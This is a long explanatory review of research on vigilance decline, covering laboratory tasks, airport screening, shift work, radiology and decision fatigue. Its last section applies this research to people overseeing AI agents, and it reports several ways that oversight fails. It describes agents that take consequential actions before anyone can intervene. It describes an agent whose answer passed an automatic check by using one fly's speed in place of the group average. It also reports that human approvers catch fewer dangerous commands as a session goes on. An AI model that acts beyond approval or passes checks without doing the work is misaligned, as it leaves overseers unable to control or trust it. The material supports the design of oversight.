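Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, tested whether breaks or cues prevent the decline in performance, using 498 people. Some briefly switched tasks during the watch, and others received cues unrelated to its content, which should rouse people if mindlessness is the problem. Performance declined equally in all groups, including the comparison groups. The statistical analysis favoured no difference between the groups, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one. The groups also did not differ in how often they reported thinking about something else.

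A later experiment from the same laboratory tested rests and brief switches of goal. The first rest reversed the decline, but the second did not, and the switches made no difference. Given the larger sample and this further failure, an employer shouldn't count on a momentary diversion to keep reviewers alert. Jenkins's result is still plausible, since his interruptions were longer and came much more often than twice in 50 minutes.

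### Resting or doing something else

A break can give people distance from their work, a different kind of activity or a chance to recover their energy. Many breaks at work combine all three, but a reviewer who stops reading logs to answer email has changed activity without resting. Schumann et al. argue that researchers still lack good theories and methods for studying how rest restores attention.

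In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) compared several ways of spending a break. In their larger experiment, 521 students watched small ovals flash up every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key if one was 25 millimetres from the centre of the screen instead of 20. After three and a half minutes, each student spent just under two minutes resting, doing another task or carrying on with the original one. The table compares the periods before and after this interruption. A′ measures sensitivity, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect discrimination.

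| During the interruption | A′ before | A′ after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.860 | 0.913 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembered letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | 4 ms slower |
| Watched for the letter O | 0.867 | 0.871 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembered the positions of dots | 0.863 | 0.853 | 18 ms slower |
| Carried on with the ovals | 0.874 | 0.831 | 41 ms slower |

The average A′ across all five groups had been 0.900 at the start, so the students who rested seem to have recovered completely. Judging by McCarley and colleagues' simulations of A′, some of their gain may only reflect a change in criterion. The session also lasted only about seven minutes, and a rest may help less after an hour.

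Helton and Russell predicted that an interruption would help less if it used the same mental resources as the main task. Of the 120 possible orders for the five groups, two fitted this prediction, and the results matched one of the two on each measure. A match on a given measure would happen by chance about once in 60 tries. But the opportunity-cost account also implies that resting is best and carrying on is worst. With those two places fixed, only six orders remain, and two of them fit Helton and Russell's prediction, so the chance of a match rises to one in three. The three middle groups were also too close together to rank with confidence. The experiment is good evidence that rest helps, but weaker evidence that it works by refilling a depleted resource.

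In *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand* (2016), Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues interrupted a watch with either a rest or a different visual task. The task reduced the slowing of responses as much as resting did, even though people rated it as more demanding than the watch. They also found the watch more boring than the task, which suggests that the relief from monotony helped. But people who had no break detected just as many targets, so the experiment shows a benefit only for response speed.

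*Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, by Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, did find an effect on accuracy. Participants did a version of the SART, the digit task from the research on mindlessness. Halfway through, 15 students watched a three-minute film of landscapes, 17 did the Stroop test, which involves conflicting colours and words, and 13 carried on with the task. Accuracy fell significantly only in those who carried on. The groups are too small to show whether the film or the test worked better.

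The students' minds wandered more over time in all three groups, with or without a break. The breaks preserved accuracy when students said they were focused, but had no detectable effect when they said they weren't. If this holds for review work, a break may make reviewers more accurate when they are paying attention, but may not reduce the number of entries they click past.

#### Interruptions during the watch

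Extra stimulation during the watch doesn't seem to help. Bergum and Lehr had some trainees respond to additional lights that were easy to distinguish from real signals, and had others switch off a loud tone six times an hour. Over 135 minutes, neither group detected more real signals than trainees without these interruptions, and if anything they detected fewer.

Visits from a senior soldier worked better. A lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant entered the booth about four times during the watch and pointed out any signal the trainee had missed. Trainees who received these visits detected significantly more signals than unsupervised trainees, but their detection still fell early in the session. The visits combined an interruption, feedback and the presence of someone who cared about the result. Mackworth's telephone message also came from someone who wanted the observer to do well, which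 may be why it helped when tones and lights did not.

### Europe's 20-minute limit

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) limits time on task in airport security. People who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, followed by at least ten minutes without images. The same limit applies to hold baggage only if the flow of images is uninterrupted.

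The regulation does not require rest. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) explains that checkpoint screeners comply by moving to another position after 20 minutes. Rotating is harder to organise in a remote screening room, where there may be no other job for them to do. Keeping one screen in constant use under the rule takes one and a half screeners.

The 20-minute limit resembles the early laboratory results, in which most of the decline happened within about half an hour. But *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) describes it as a precaution set without clear evidence of how long screeners can sustain their performance. The regulation was still in force in February 2026, when *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (European Commission, 2026) amended it. The Commission called the amendments minor, which suggests but doesn't prove that the limit survived.

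#### An hour without a break

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested the 20-minute limit on continuous screening with professional screeners, who inspected simulated cabin baggage for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked straight through. Performance did not decline in either group, and the breaks did not affect it.

According to the CASRA newsletter, screeners had 12 seconds to decide whether a bag was safe. If they rejected it, they also had to mark the suspicious item and classify it as a gun, a knife or a bomb. The hit rate stayed level for the full hour, while false alarms fell slightly in the first 20 minutes and then levelled off. *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* (2019), a conference paper by the same researchers, describes this early change as a shift in how readily screeners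 reported a threat.

Detection did not decline among the screeners who worked without breaks, so the experiment could not show whether breaks restore it. It does show that professionals can sometimes screen for an hour without getting worse, at least once, in a quiet room, when they know they are being tested. CASRA acknowledges these limits and recommends that airports run careful pilots before extending sessions. At working airports, hits did decline when screeners inspected bags quickly, so the case for longer sessions is weakest at a busy checkpoint.

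#### Feeling better and detecting more

The breaks did reduce distress. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), screeners who had breaks averaged 1.4 and those who didn't averaged 1.7. Both averages are low, but scores varied more in the group without breaks, so some people found the hour much harder than the average suggests. CASRA warns that the extra stress could become a problem if screeners worked an hour without breaks several times a day for months.

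A benefit of this kind can justify a break even if detection doesn't change, but it makes reviewers' opinions a poor measure of whether a break schedule improves detection.

### How long should a break be, and when?

McCormack's result suggests that longer breaks help more, but the advantage may not last. In an experiment in Singapore, 71 people listened to a tone every three seconds for three 15-minute blocks and reported any tone that became quieter at its end. They had breaks of one, five or ten minutes between blocks. Their responses sped up most after a ten-minute break, with no clear difference between one-minute and five-minute breaks.

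However, responses slowed down more quickly after a ten-minute break than after a one-minute one. On average, people were back to their pre-break speed within five to seven minutes, whatever the length of the break, but this average is imprecise because people differed greatly. The length of the break made no difference to the hit rate, which fell by about seven percentage points from the first block to the third despite the two breaks. Everyone had breaks, so the experiment can't show how far detection would have fallen without them.

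Detection may not return to its starting level after a break, even though time on task resets to zero. Mackworth's observers recovered fully after a half-hour break, and Helton and Russell's students after a break of less than two minutes, but both groups had worked only a short time. The people in Singapore did not recover fully, and neither did the English mammogram readers, whose recall rate after a short break was lower than at the start of the day. A reliability estimate therefore needs a separate figure for how much detection each break restores.

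The best break length may also depend on the time of day. Boucsein and Thum found in 1997 that short breaks were enough to relieve fatigue early in a working day, but people needed longer ones towards the end. They measured fatigue, so this is only indirect evidence about detection.

Frequent short breaks take much less time than the European schedule. For the reviewer with the two-hour queue, pausing for 30 seconds every five minutes, as in Jenkins's experiment, would add about 12 minutes. Resting for ten minutes after each half-hour, as Bergum and Lehr's trainees did, would add 30 minutes, and the European schedule would add 50. Nobody has compared all three on the same task, so a team could start with the 30-second pauses and check whether reviewers still miss more test items late in a session.

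People should also know when a break will end. Helton and Russell argue that waiting for an unannounced restart can itself become a vigilance task, so they displayed the time remaining about every 20 seconds. Knowing when the work will end has a more mixed effect. When Bergum and Lehr told trainees how long the watch would last, detections rose by 18 percent from the fourth fifth of the session to the last, while trainees who weren't told didn't improve. But the informed trainees tended to do worse over the whole session, perhaps because they saved effort for the end.

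#### Letting people choose

*'I need a break'* (Waldfogle, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether breaks help more when people choose how long to rest. One group chose, a second had breaks matched to those choices but no say in them, and a third had no break. Detection performance declined in all three groups, and distress rose. People who chose their own break made fewer false alarms afterwards than people who had no choice, but they also had a stricter criterion, which could lead a reviewer to catch fewer rare harmful entries.

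People may also stop too late, as some airport screeners seem to have done when the pace was fast, or rest too little. In 1989, Henning and colleagues studied experienced data-entry operators who chose how long to pause, and concluded that their breaks were too short for full recovery. A fixed maximum session length, with the freedom to stop earlier, would protect reviewers who don't notice they are getting worse without forcing the others to continue when they are tired.

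## What does a long shift add to the decline within a session?

A break resets time on task to zero, but it doesn't undo the hours a reviewer has already worked or the sleep they have missed. Suppose a reviewer sleeps badly during the day, starts work at ten in the evening, and comes back from a break at 4:40 in the morning. At five o'clock they have been reading for only 20 minutes, but they have been at work for seven hours, they are short of sleep, and it is a time when people are normally asleep. Any of these could make them miss a harmful entry.

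Comparing the start of a shift with the end can't show whether the time of day or the number of hours worked is responsible for a difference in performance. If everyone starts at ten, everyone still there at five has worked seven hours, and no statistical adjustment can separate two quantities that always rise together. Some other comparisons are better at separating them.

| Comparison | What it measures | What else could explain a difference |
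|---|---|---|
| Successive half-hours after a break, averaged over several sessions | Minutes since the last break | Changes in the work between breaks |
| The same number of minutes after an early break and a late one | Hours worked, time of day and time awake combined | Incomplete recovery during the breaks |
| People who started at different times, compared at the same time of day | Hours worked | Early starters may have been awake longer |
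| The same people after day and night shifts of equal length | Time of day and sleep loss combined | Different work at night |
| The same hour on the first and fourth night in a row | Sleep loss that builds up | Other fatigue from the working week |

### Accidents by hour of shift

Most of the evidence on hours worked comes from accident records. Folkard and Tucker (2003), in *Shift work, safety and productivity*, concluded that safety declines with hours on duty, with time since the last break and over successive night shifts. Folkard and Lombardi (2006), in *Modeling the Impact of the Components of Long Work Hours on Injuries*, estimated the size of each effect. For hours on duty, they averaged four data sets, three from national accident statistics, all corrected in some way for the number of people at work. Risk was slightly raised from the second to the fifth hour, then climbed increasingly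 fast towards the twelfth. Average risk was 13 percent higher on a 10-hour shift than on an 8-hour one, and 27.5 percent higher on a 12-hour shift.

These averages understate the risk in the last few hours. If risk averages 1 over the first eight hours and 1.275 over all twelve, it must average about 1.8 over the last four, and about 2.0 over the last two. This roughly matches the review *Shift and night work and long working hours*, which reports that the risk at around 12 hours is twice the risk at 8.

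Matre, Skogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, were more cautious. In the three better studies of very long days, people who worked more than 12 hours had 24 percent more incidents than those who worked 8 or fewer (confidence interval 11 to 40 percent). They found no clear increase for days of more than 8 hours, so the case against 9- or 10-hour shifts is much weaker than the case against 13-hour ones. They rated the certainty of all this evidence as low.

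Time since the last break may matter just as much. In *Rest breaks and accident risk*, Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald (2003) examined three years of accident records from an engineering company where workers had a break after every two hours. The risk in the last half-hour before a break was 2.08 times the risk in the first half-hour after one (confidence interval 1.73 to 2.43). Risk fell back almost to its starting level after each break, whether of 10, 15 or 45 minutes. The pattern was similar in all three two-hour periods, by day and by night, which suggests that hours worked added little risk during a shift of ordinary length.

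Tucker, Lombardi and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact of Rest Breaks on Temporal Trends in Injury Risk*, did not find the same steady doubling in 4,645 injuries at another engineering company. Risk rose from the first half-hour to the second and then mostly levelled off. As at the first company, the trend was similar on morning, afternoon and night shifts. Interviews with 407 people who had injured their hands in various jobs showed the same early rise and plateau. The researchers suggest that the first company was unusual because its work was highly repetitive and largely paced by machines.

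That plateau resembles the curve in many vigilance experiments, but accident figures are a poor basis for a fatigue multiplier on a reviewer's miss probability. People can be injured taking a risk they saw clearly, and an inspector who starts to require more evidence before reporting a target can miss more targets without any accident happening.

People also don't report every injury. Folkard and Lombardi describe a company where workers reported far fewer injuries at night than by day. A female nurse treated the mostly male workforce at a clinic during the day, but the clinic was closed at night and male security guards gave first aid. At one site in the 2006 study, reported injuries fell sharply in the last half-hour of the shift, probably because filling in the form would have made people late getting home. Such under-reporting could hide an increase in risk at the end of a shift.

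### Four hours of baggage images

There is less evidence on inspection itself over several hours. *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007) analysed data from 66 airport screeners who inspected simulated X-ray images of cabin bags without a break for four hours or until they had seen 1,000 images. The hit rate was significantly lower in the third and fourth hours than in the first, but not in the second. False alarms had already fallen by the second hour. Sensitivity, measured by A′, did not change, so the screeners seem to have become less willing to report a threat.

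Screeners also searched for less time. Ghylin and colleagues used a model to divide each response time into time spent searching the image and time spent on everything else, including deciding about a suspicious object. Search time before a hit fell over the session, but the rest of the response time did not. Practice alone should also have made screeners quicker at recognising threats. The drop in search time looks more like the early quitting that researchers have found in working airports and mammography.

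The experiment shows that performance can get worse well after the first half-hour, when most laboratory curves have flattened. Buser and her colleagues' one-hour experiment was too short to show such a late decline. But because nobody had a break, the third hour of the test was also the third hour of continuous watching, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hours worked from the effect of time on task. The published results also omit how far the hit rate fell, for security reasons.

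Breaks may limit how much a long shift adds to the decline. Ghylin and colleagues cite a study by Spencer and Schurman (1995) in which inspectors used electrical currents to find flaws in metal. The inspectors worked for four hours at their own pace and took breaks when they wanted, and neither hits nor false alarms changed significantly between the first and second halves. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the result fits the accident data, in which risk started again from nearly the same level after each break.

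### Radiologists late in the shift

Radiologists work long and overnight shifts, and hospitals have records of their errors because a second doctor often checks their reports. Health Imaging's *Long hours, high volumes escalate likelihood of radiologist error* describes an analysis by Hanna and colleagues of nearly three million scans that radiologists read remotely in 2015. About 15 reports in 10,000 contained a major error. Shifts with an error averaged 9.0 hours, compared with 8.0 for those without, and errors were most frequent after the tenth hour.

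But longer shifts also contain more scans. At 15 errors per 10,000 scans, a shift with 60 scans has a 9 percent chance of including at least one error, and a shift with 120 has a 16 percent chance, even if the radiologist never tires. To show fatigue, a study would need the error rate per scan in each hour.

*Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) reports error rates for 10,090 scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The 32 radiologists made clinically important errors on 2.0 percent of scans during the day and 3.0 percent at night. During night assignments, the rate rose from 2.5 percent in the first half to 3.7 percent in the second. This is good evidence that radiologists read scans less accurately late in a night shift, but it can't show why, because hours worked and time awake both increase as the night goes on.

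The difficulty of the scan seems to matter too. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, compared 5.9 million reports by time of day. Major errors rose from 0.13 percent by day to 0.14 percent overnight for common types of scan, and from 0.15 to 0.23 percent for advanced types.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, found the opposite at a Shanghai hospital. Senior doctors corrected 28.9 percent of reports from the first half of day shifts and 22.2 percent from the second. On night shifts, corrections fell from 22.9 to 19.0 percent. But the workload also fell, most of all at night, when it went from 30 reports an hour to 10. The senior doctors were on shift themselves when they checked the reports, so they may have become less thorough as they tired. An employer who uses a second reviewer to measure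 the first has the same problem if both work the same hours.

### Sleep loss and time of day

Folkard and Lombardi pooled accident data and found that risk was 15 percent higher on afternoon shifts than on morning shifts, and 28 percent higher on night shifts. Sleep can't fully explain this pattern, because people usually sleep much longer before an afternoon shift than before a morning one.

The rise in risk over successive nights is clearer evidence of sleep loss. Compared with the first night in a row, risk was 6 percent higher on the second, 17 percent higher on the third and 36 percent higher on the fourth. The time of day and shift length were the same each night, so the cause must have built up from one night to the next. Risk also rose over successive day shifts, but by only 17 percent by the fourth. General tiredness from the working week could account for about that much of the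 increase at night, and short daytime sleep is a likely cause of the rest.

Researchers usually measure the effect of sleep loss on attention with the psychomotor vigilance task. For ten minutes, a signal appears at random intervals, typically two to ten seconds apart, and the person presses a button as quickly as possible each time. Hemmerich and colleagues list lapses, false alarms and variation in response time among the task's measures. By convention, a lapse is any response slower than half a second. This differs from a reviewer's lapse, which is a failure to process an entry at all, but someone who briefly falls asleep will have both. Because the signals are frequent and obvious, the task mainly tests whether people are awake enough to respond and places little demand on sensitivity.

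Sleep loss makes these lapses much more common. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, limited some volunteers to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. Their lapses increased over that time, and they came to perform as poorly as people who had gone one or two whole nights without sleep. Yet they felt only slightly sleepier, so reviewers cannot rely on their own sense of whether they are fit to work.

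Sleep loss can also make the decline within a session worse. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) reports that the effects of sleep loss on thinking grow with time on task. It also describes microsleeps, in which people fall asleep for a few seconds, often without noticing and sometimes with their eyes open. A reviewer could click through several entries in this state. The accident studies did not find this interaction, since risk rose after a break in much the same way by day and by night. But factory workers move about, and may find it easier to stay awake than someone reading a screen.

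Aquino and colleagues also describe an experiment in which radiologists looked for fractures in 20 X-rays after a day shift and again after an overnight shift, both nine hours long. They were less accurate after the overnight shift and took longer, averaging 36 seconds per case instead of 25. Mammogram readers and baggage screeners, by contrast, speed up as a session goes on. An employer might therefore use decision times as a rough guide to the cause of a decline, since unusually slow decisions could suggest sleep loss and unusually fast ones early quitting.

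*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) likewise distinguishes between fatigue from monotonous work, fatigue from demanding work, and sleep-related fatigue. This matters for scheduling because a ten-minute break can relieve the first two but can't replace a night's sleep.

Some people cope well with night work. In one study that Aquino and colleagues cite, pediatric radiologists had their lowest error rates between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., even though they had the most scans to read then. People who choose night work may tolerate it better, so its average effect is a poor guide to how a team of volunteers will perform.

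### Do repeated decisions drift towards the default?

Long shifts might also cause decision fatigue, a proposed tendency to settle for the easy default more often after making many decisions in a row. A reviewer's default is to pass an entry as harmless, so decision fatigue would look like a stricter criterion for flagging entries.

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who had two meal breaks a day. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a break, the rate returned to about 65 percent. Refusal is the default because it leaves the prisoner's situation unchanged.

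Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected in the same year that the cases did not come in random order. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners were less likely to get parole no matter when the boards heard them. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation, but this doesn't rule out other differences between early and late cases.

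Glöckner showed in 2016 that the timing of breaks alone could produce part of the pattern. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long when a break is near, the last cases before the break will mostly be refusals, even if no judge has become harsher. The parole study is therefore weak evidence that judges' decisions change with fatigue, and very weak evidence that they change by close to 65 percentage points.

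The more recent *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson and colleagues, 2025) examined a much larger set of decisions, made by nurses on a Swedish medical helpline who judged how urgently callers needed care. The researchers specified their predictions before the analysis, and the results favoured no effect over even a small one.

The falling recall rate in the English mammography trial looks like such a drift, and case order can't explain it. But the readers also sped up, so they may have been searching less rather than falling back on a default. The nurses had to question each caller and choose between several levels of urgency, so they had less room to do either. A log reviewer who can pass an entry with one click is more like the mammogram readers. An employer can check for a similar drift by shuffling the entries, staggering reviewers'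 start times, and comparing how many entries they report at the same time of day after different numbers of hours at work.

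## Does the same decline occur when people oversee AI?

Few researchers have measured whether people who oversee AI miss more errors as a session goes on, but psychologists have studied similar work, such as supervising automated cars, aircraft systems and drones. How well those results apply depends on the kind of oversight, because someone watching an AI system act has much less control over the pace than someone reading its output afterwards.

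### Three kinds of oversight work

Much of this work now involves AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps by running commands, editing files or using websites. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish monitoring an agent while it works from auditing its actions afterwards. They treat approving individual actions as monitoring, but approval places different demands on attention because the agent waits for an answer.

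| | Watching an agent live | Approving actions one by one | Reading a queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of harmful items | Unknown | Unknown, probably low | Higher if software flags suspicious items first |
| Event rate | Often faster than people can read | Up to hundreds of prompts a session | As fast as the reviewer reads |
| Pacing | The agent continues unless someone stops it | The agent waits | Each item stays until the reviewer decides |
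| Judgment | Does this step fit the goal and the plan? | Is this command safe? | Did the agent break a rule, and where? |
| Closest evidence | Radar and automated driving | Baggage screening and the SART | Mammography |

#### Watching live

A person watching an agent live has to notice a bad step in time to stop it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched recordings of an agent using websites. They could pause or skip, and letting the recording play on counted as approval, so a lapse in attention had the same result as a decision to approve.

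*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents. In 60 of them, nobody had a chance to intervene, because the agent either finished a consequential action faster than anyone could reasonably respond or never paused for approval. A fully alert person could not have stopped these actions either, so the incidents are not evidence of a vigilance decrement.

Many periods of AI oversight may be too short for a vigilance decrement to appear. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68 percent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. But the same person may supervise one run after another, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes leaving newer models to work for hours on large tasks.

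The watcher usually has to compare each step with a plan held in memory, but a good display can reduce that burden. In the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, one task was to classify a fly's leg as planted or swinging. A researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate as a fly walks, so a glance at the plot could show that something had gone wrong. However, labels shifted by a single video frame would still look plausible.

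#### Approving one action at a time

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some users turn the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Answering that many is tedious, but the rate may still be low. Three hundred prompts over four hours, for example, would average 1.25 a minute, well below the five events a minute at which Jerison and Pickett's observers showed no decline.

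Approving an AI's requests resembles the SART, the digit task in which pressing the key soon becomes automatic, because "approve" is nearly always the right answer. Unlike a digit, a prompt stays on the screen until the reviewer answers, so a brief lapse does less harm.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and suggests that review can become habitual. The approval rate alone isn't enough to show this, because if 2 percent of the commands were harmful, a reviewer who never made a mistake would approve 98 percent.

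Some prompts also give reviewers too little to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 incident reports, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. A command to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. The missing information lowers reviewers' sensitivity from the first prompt, and a break won't restore it.

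Reviewers don't always agree on what counts as a target. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So a reviewer's hit rate on such actions depends partly on whose labels the employer treats as correct.

#### Reading a queue afterwards

Someone who reads records afterwards can set their own pace, as the English mammogram readers did. But a single record can be very long. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. Reading those messages at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, and most of the decline in laboratory tasks happens in about that time.

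Reviewers who read only the final answer work faster but can miss the problem. Another agent in the biology laboratory had to average the speeds of a group of flies. It used the speed of just one fly, which happened to be close enough to the average to pass the automatic check. The team found the error only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

Flagging changes the prevalence of targets among the entries a reviewer reads. Suppose software screens the 600-entry queue, which contains 12 harmful entries, and flags 90 percent of the harmful entries and 5 percent of the harmless ones. The reviewer then receives about 40 entries, 11 of them harmful, so prevalence rises from 2 to 27 percent. This should make the reviewer more willing to report an entry as harmful, but nobody reads the harmful entry that the software missed.

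### Evidence from aircraft systems, cars and drones

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied people who supervised an automated system while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at detecting the automation's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both cases. The researchers called this "complacency", because people seemed to check less once the automation had proved consistent.

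*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) describes an experiment closer to overseeing a reliable agent, because the automation failed only once. One group tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored the engines at the same time in a flight simulation. Another group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. In the groups with three tasks and with the simple task, more people caught a failure when it happened in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten. The people who only monitored the engines did equally well in both periods.

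The decline therefore appeared in the busiest group and in the group with the simplest task. This seems to fit the idea that there is an ideal amount of work between overload and boredom, though other experiments have struggled to reproduce that pattern. Each person had only one failure to catch, so the experiment shows how many people noticed it but can't show how any individual's hit rate changed. It still suggests that someone who answers email while an agent runs may become less likely to notice a failure, even if they could monitor the agent well with nothing else to do.

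#### Automated driving

A person in a partly automated car has to watch for hazards the car can't detect. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), people supervised a simulated car for 40 minutes. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on and responded more slowly to those they did detect.

In a follow-up experiment with 60 drivers, the simulated car passed another vehicle at an intersection every two or four seconds. Each vehicle was visible for only a third of a second, and drivers had to press a button if it had stopped too far into the road, as about 5 percent had. Detection fell between the first ten minutes and the second, then stayed level for the rest of the drive. False alarms fell too, so drivers had probably become stricter about what they reported. Training may have contributed, because 10 percent of the vehicles in the practice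 drive had stopped too far into the road.

The researchers attributed the decline to overload because drivers did worse when vehicles came faster or appeared on an unpredictable side of the road. The resource account predicts that those conditions should also make the decline steeper, but they lowered detection throughout the drive without steepening the decline significantly. The lead researcher, Eric Greenlee, said that drivers are not staying alert as they need to and that the problem "gets worse as time passes" (Rice University, 2019). The experiment supports this claim for brief, frequent hazards, but drivers on real roads rarely face a new decision every two seconds, and most approval prompts don't come that often either.

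Warnings can help a driver who has stopped watching. In the driving study from *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, a 2026 University of Washington dissertation, people took over from the car faster after an urgent warning than after a calmer one. However, a car or an agent can warn people only about problems it detects.

#### Supervising several drones

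Drone supervision is in some ways the closest of these tasks to reviewing an AI system's decisions. In one simulation, 131 students supervised four drones for two hours. In one task, software marked certain tanks in an image as enemies, and the student decided whether it was right. In another, the software counted diamonds on a map and the student checked the count. Each task came up about once every two minutes, along with several minor jobs. The software was right 87 percent of the time for half the students and 60 percent for the others.

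Students' accuracy declined most clearly on the tank task with the less accurate software. It held fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because students could see on the map that the mission was about to end. The fall was smaller and more irregular with the more accurate software. On the easier counting task, students with the more accurate software were back to their starting level in the second hour.

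The decline on the tank task came later than it does in most laboratory tasks, so an employer who tested reviewers for only 30 minutes could miss a similar decline. But the estimates are rough, because each student saw only seven to nine images of each kind per 15-minute period.

On the tank task, tired students accepted the software's answers less often, even when the software was usually right. The researchers had expected them to accept more. Students also left more images unexamined after the first 45 minutes. Growing trust in the software therefore can't explain the loss of accuracy.

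### What happens when people oversee AI agents?

In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (June 2026), Sharpe, Horne and Blacker called for experiments on people who supervise AI-assisted diagnosis and semi-autonomous vehicles. They argued that AI turns people from active searchers into passive supervisors, a role to which human attention is badly suited. They based this argument on older vigilance research and offered no new data on AI oversight.

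#### A decline over 50 prompts

Two months later Anthropic published a comparison of people with a classifier, a separate AI model used to block dangerous commands. The software vendor Hyrax reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of them. Hightower (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI engineering, gives the same percentages.

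According to Hyrax, the testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's performance did not change. This is direct evidence that people catch fewer of an agent's dangerous actions as a session continues. No other recent experiment on overseeing agents appears to have measured this decline.

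The loss of 12 percentage points is close to the average in Teichner's pooled studies. But the testers started at a much lower catch rate, where Teichner found no decline, and their rate fell by about 70 percent from its early level.

Chance is unlikely to explain why testers caught a smaller share of commands late in a session. If all the commands fell into the two groups that Hyrax describes, about 300 of them came late in a session, and testers caught around 15. At the early rate, they would have caught about 50. The difference is less certain if a few careless testers supplied most of the late commands.

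The late results could easily have come mostly from testers who were careless all along. Someone who approves everything quickly lets the agent continue and soon reaches a fiftieth prompt, while a careful tester may still be reading the tenth. Comparing the same testers early and late would remove this problem. The number of prompts is also only a rough substitute for time on task, since testers may have paused between them.

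The reported figures also don't show what changed in the testers. A rise of about 0.7 in the criterion would produce the whole decline if sensitivity stayed the same. Lapses would also produce it if testers clicked past 70 percent of the commands they would have read at the start. The number of harmless commands they blocked, early and late, would help distinguish these explanations.

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the classifier by default. Anthropic had a commercial reason to favour this result, because customers get more work done with fewer interruptions. But the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is very large, and the company was reporting a weakness in a safeguard it had relied on.

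#### Seeded defects in computer code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people each used the agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one that failed a visible check, and one that passed the check but broke a requirement (a "silent" defect).

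People fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. They saw their first-round results between rounds, so feedback and practice may have outweighed any decline. The study doesn't rule out a vigilance decrement, because each person saw only one silent defect per round and had a break for feedback. Also, two thirds of the programs were defective, whereas harmful items are usually rare in review work.

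Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had caught a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent on the task was a better guide. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair.

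A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty. If the result replicates, occasional obvious failures would do little to keep reviewers careful over a long session.

#### Studies without a measure of decline

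In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 40 to 67 percent of the actions shown to them in prompts that went beyond what their task required, depending on which permission system they used. Each person faced at most seven such actions, too few to show whether their judgment declined within a session.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 experienced graders to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Most began by regrading everything themselves and found they couldn't keep up. Some reported feeling bored or tired, and one group later designed an interface with reminders to take breaks. The researchers did not measure how many wrong marks people caught, so it is unclear whether the boredom affected detection.

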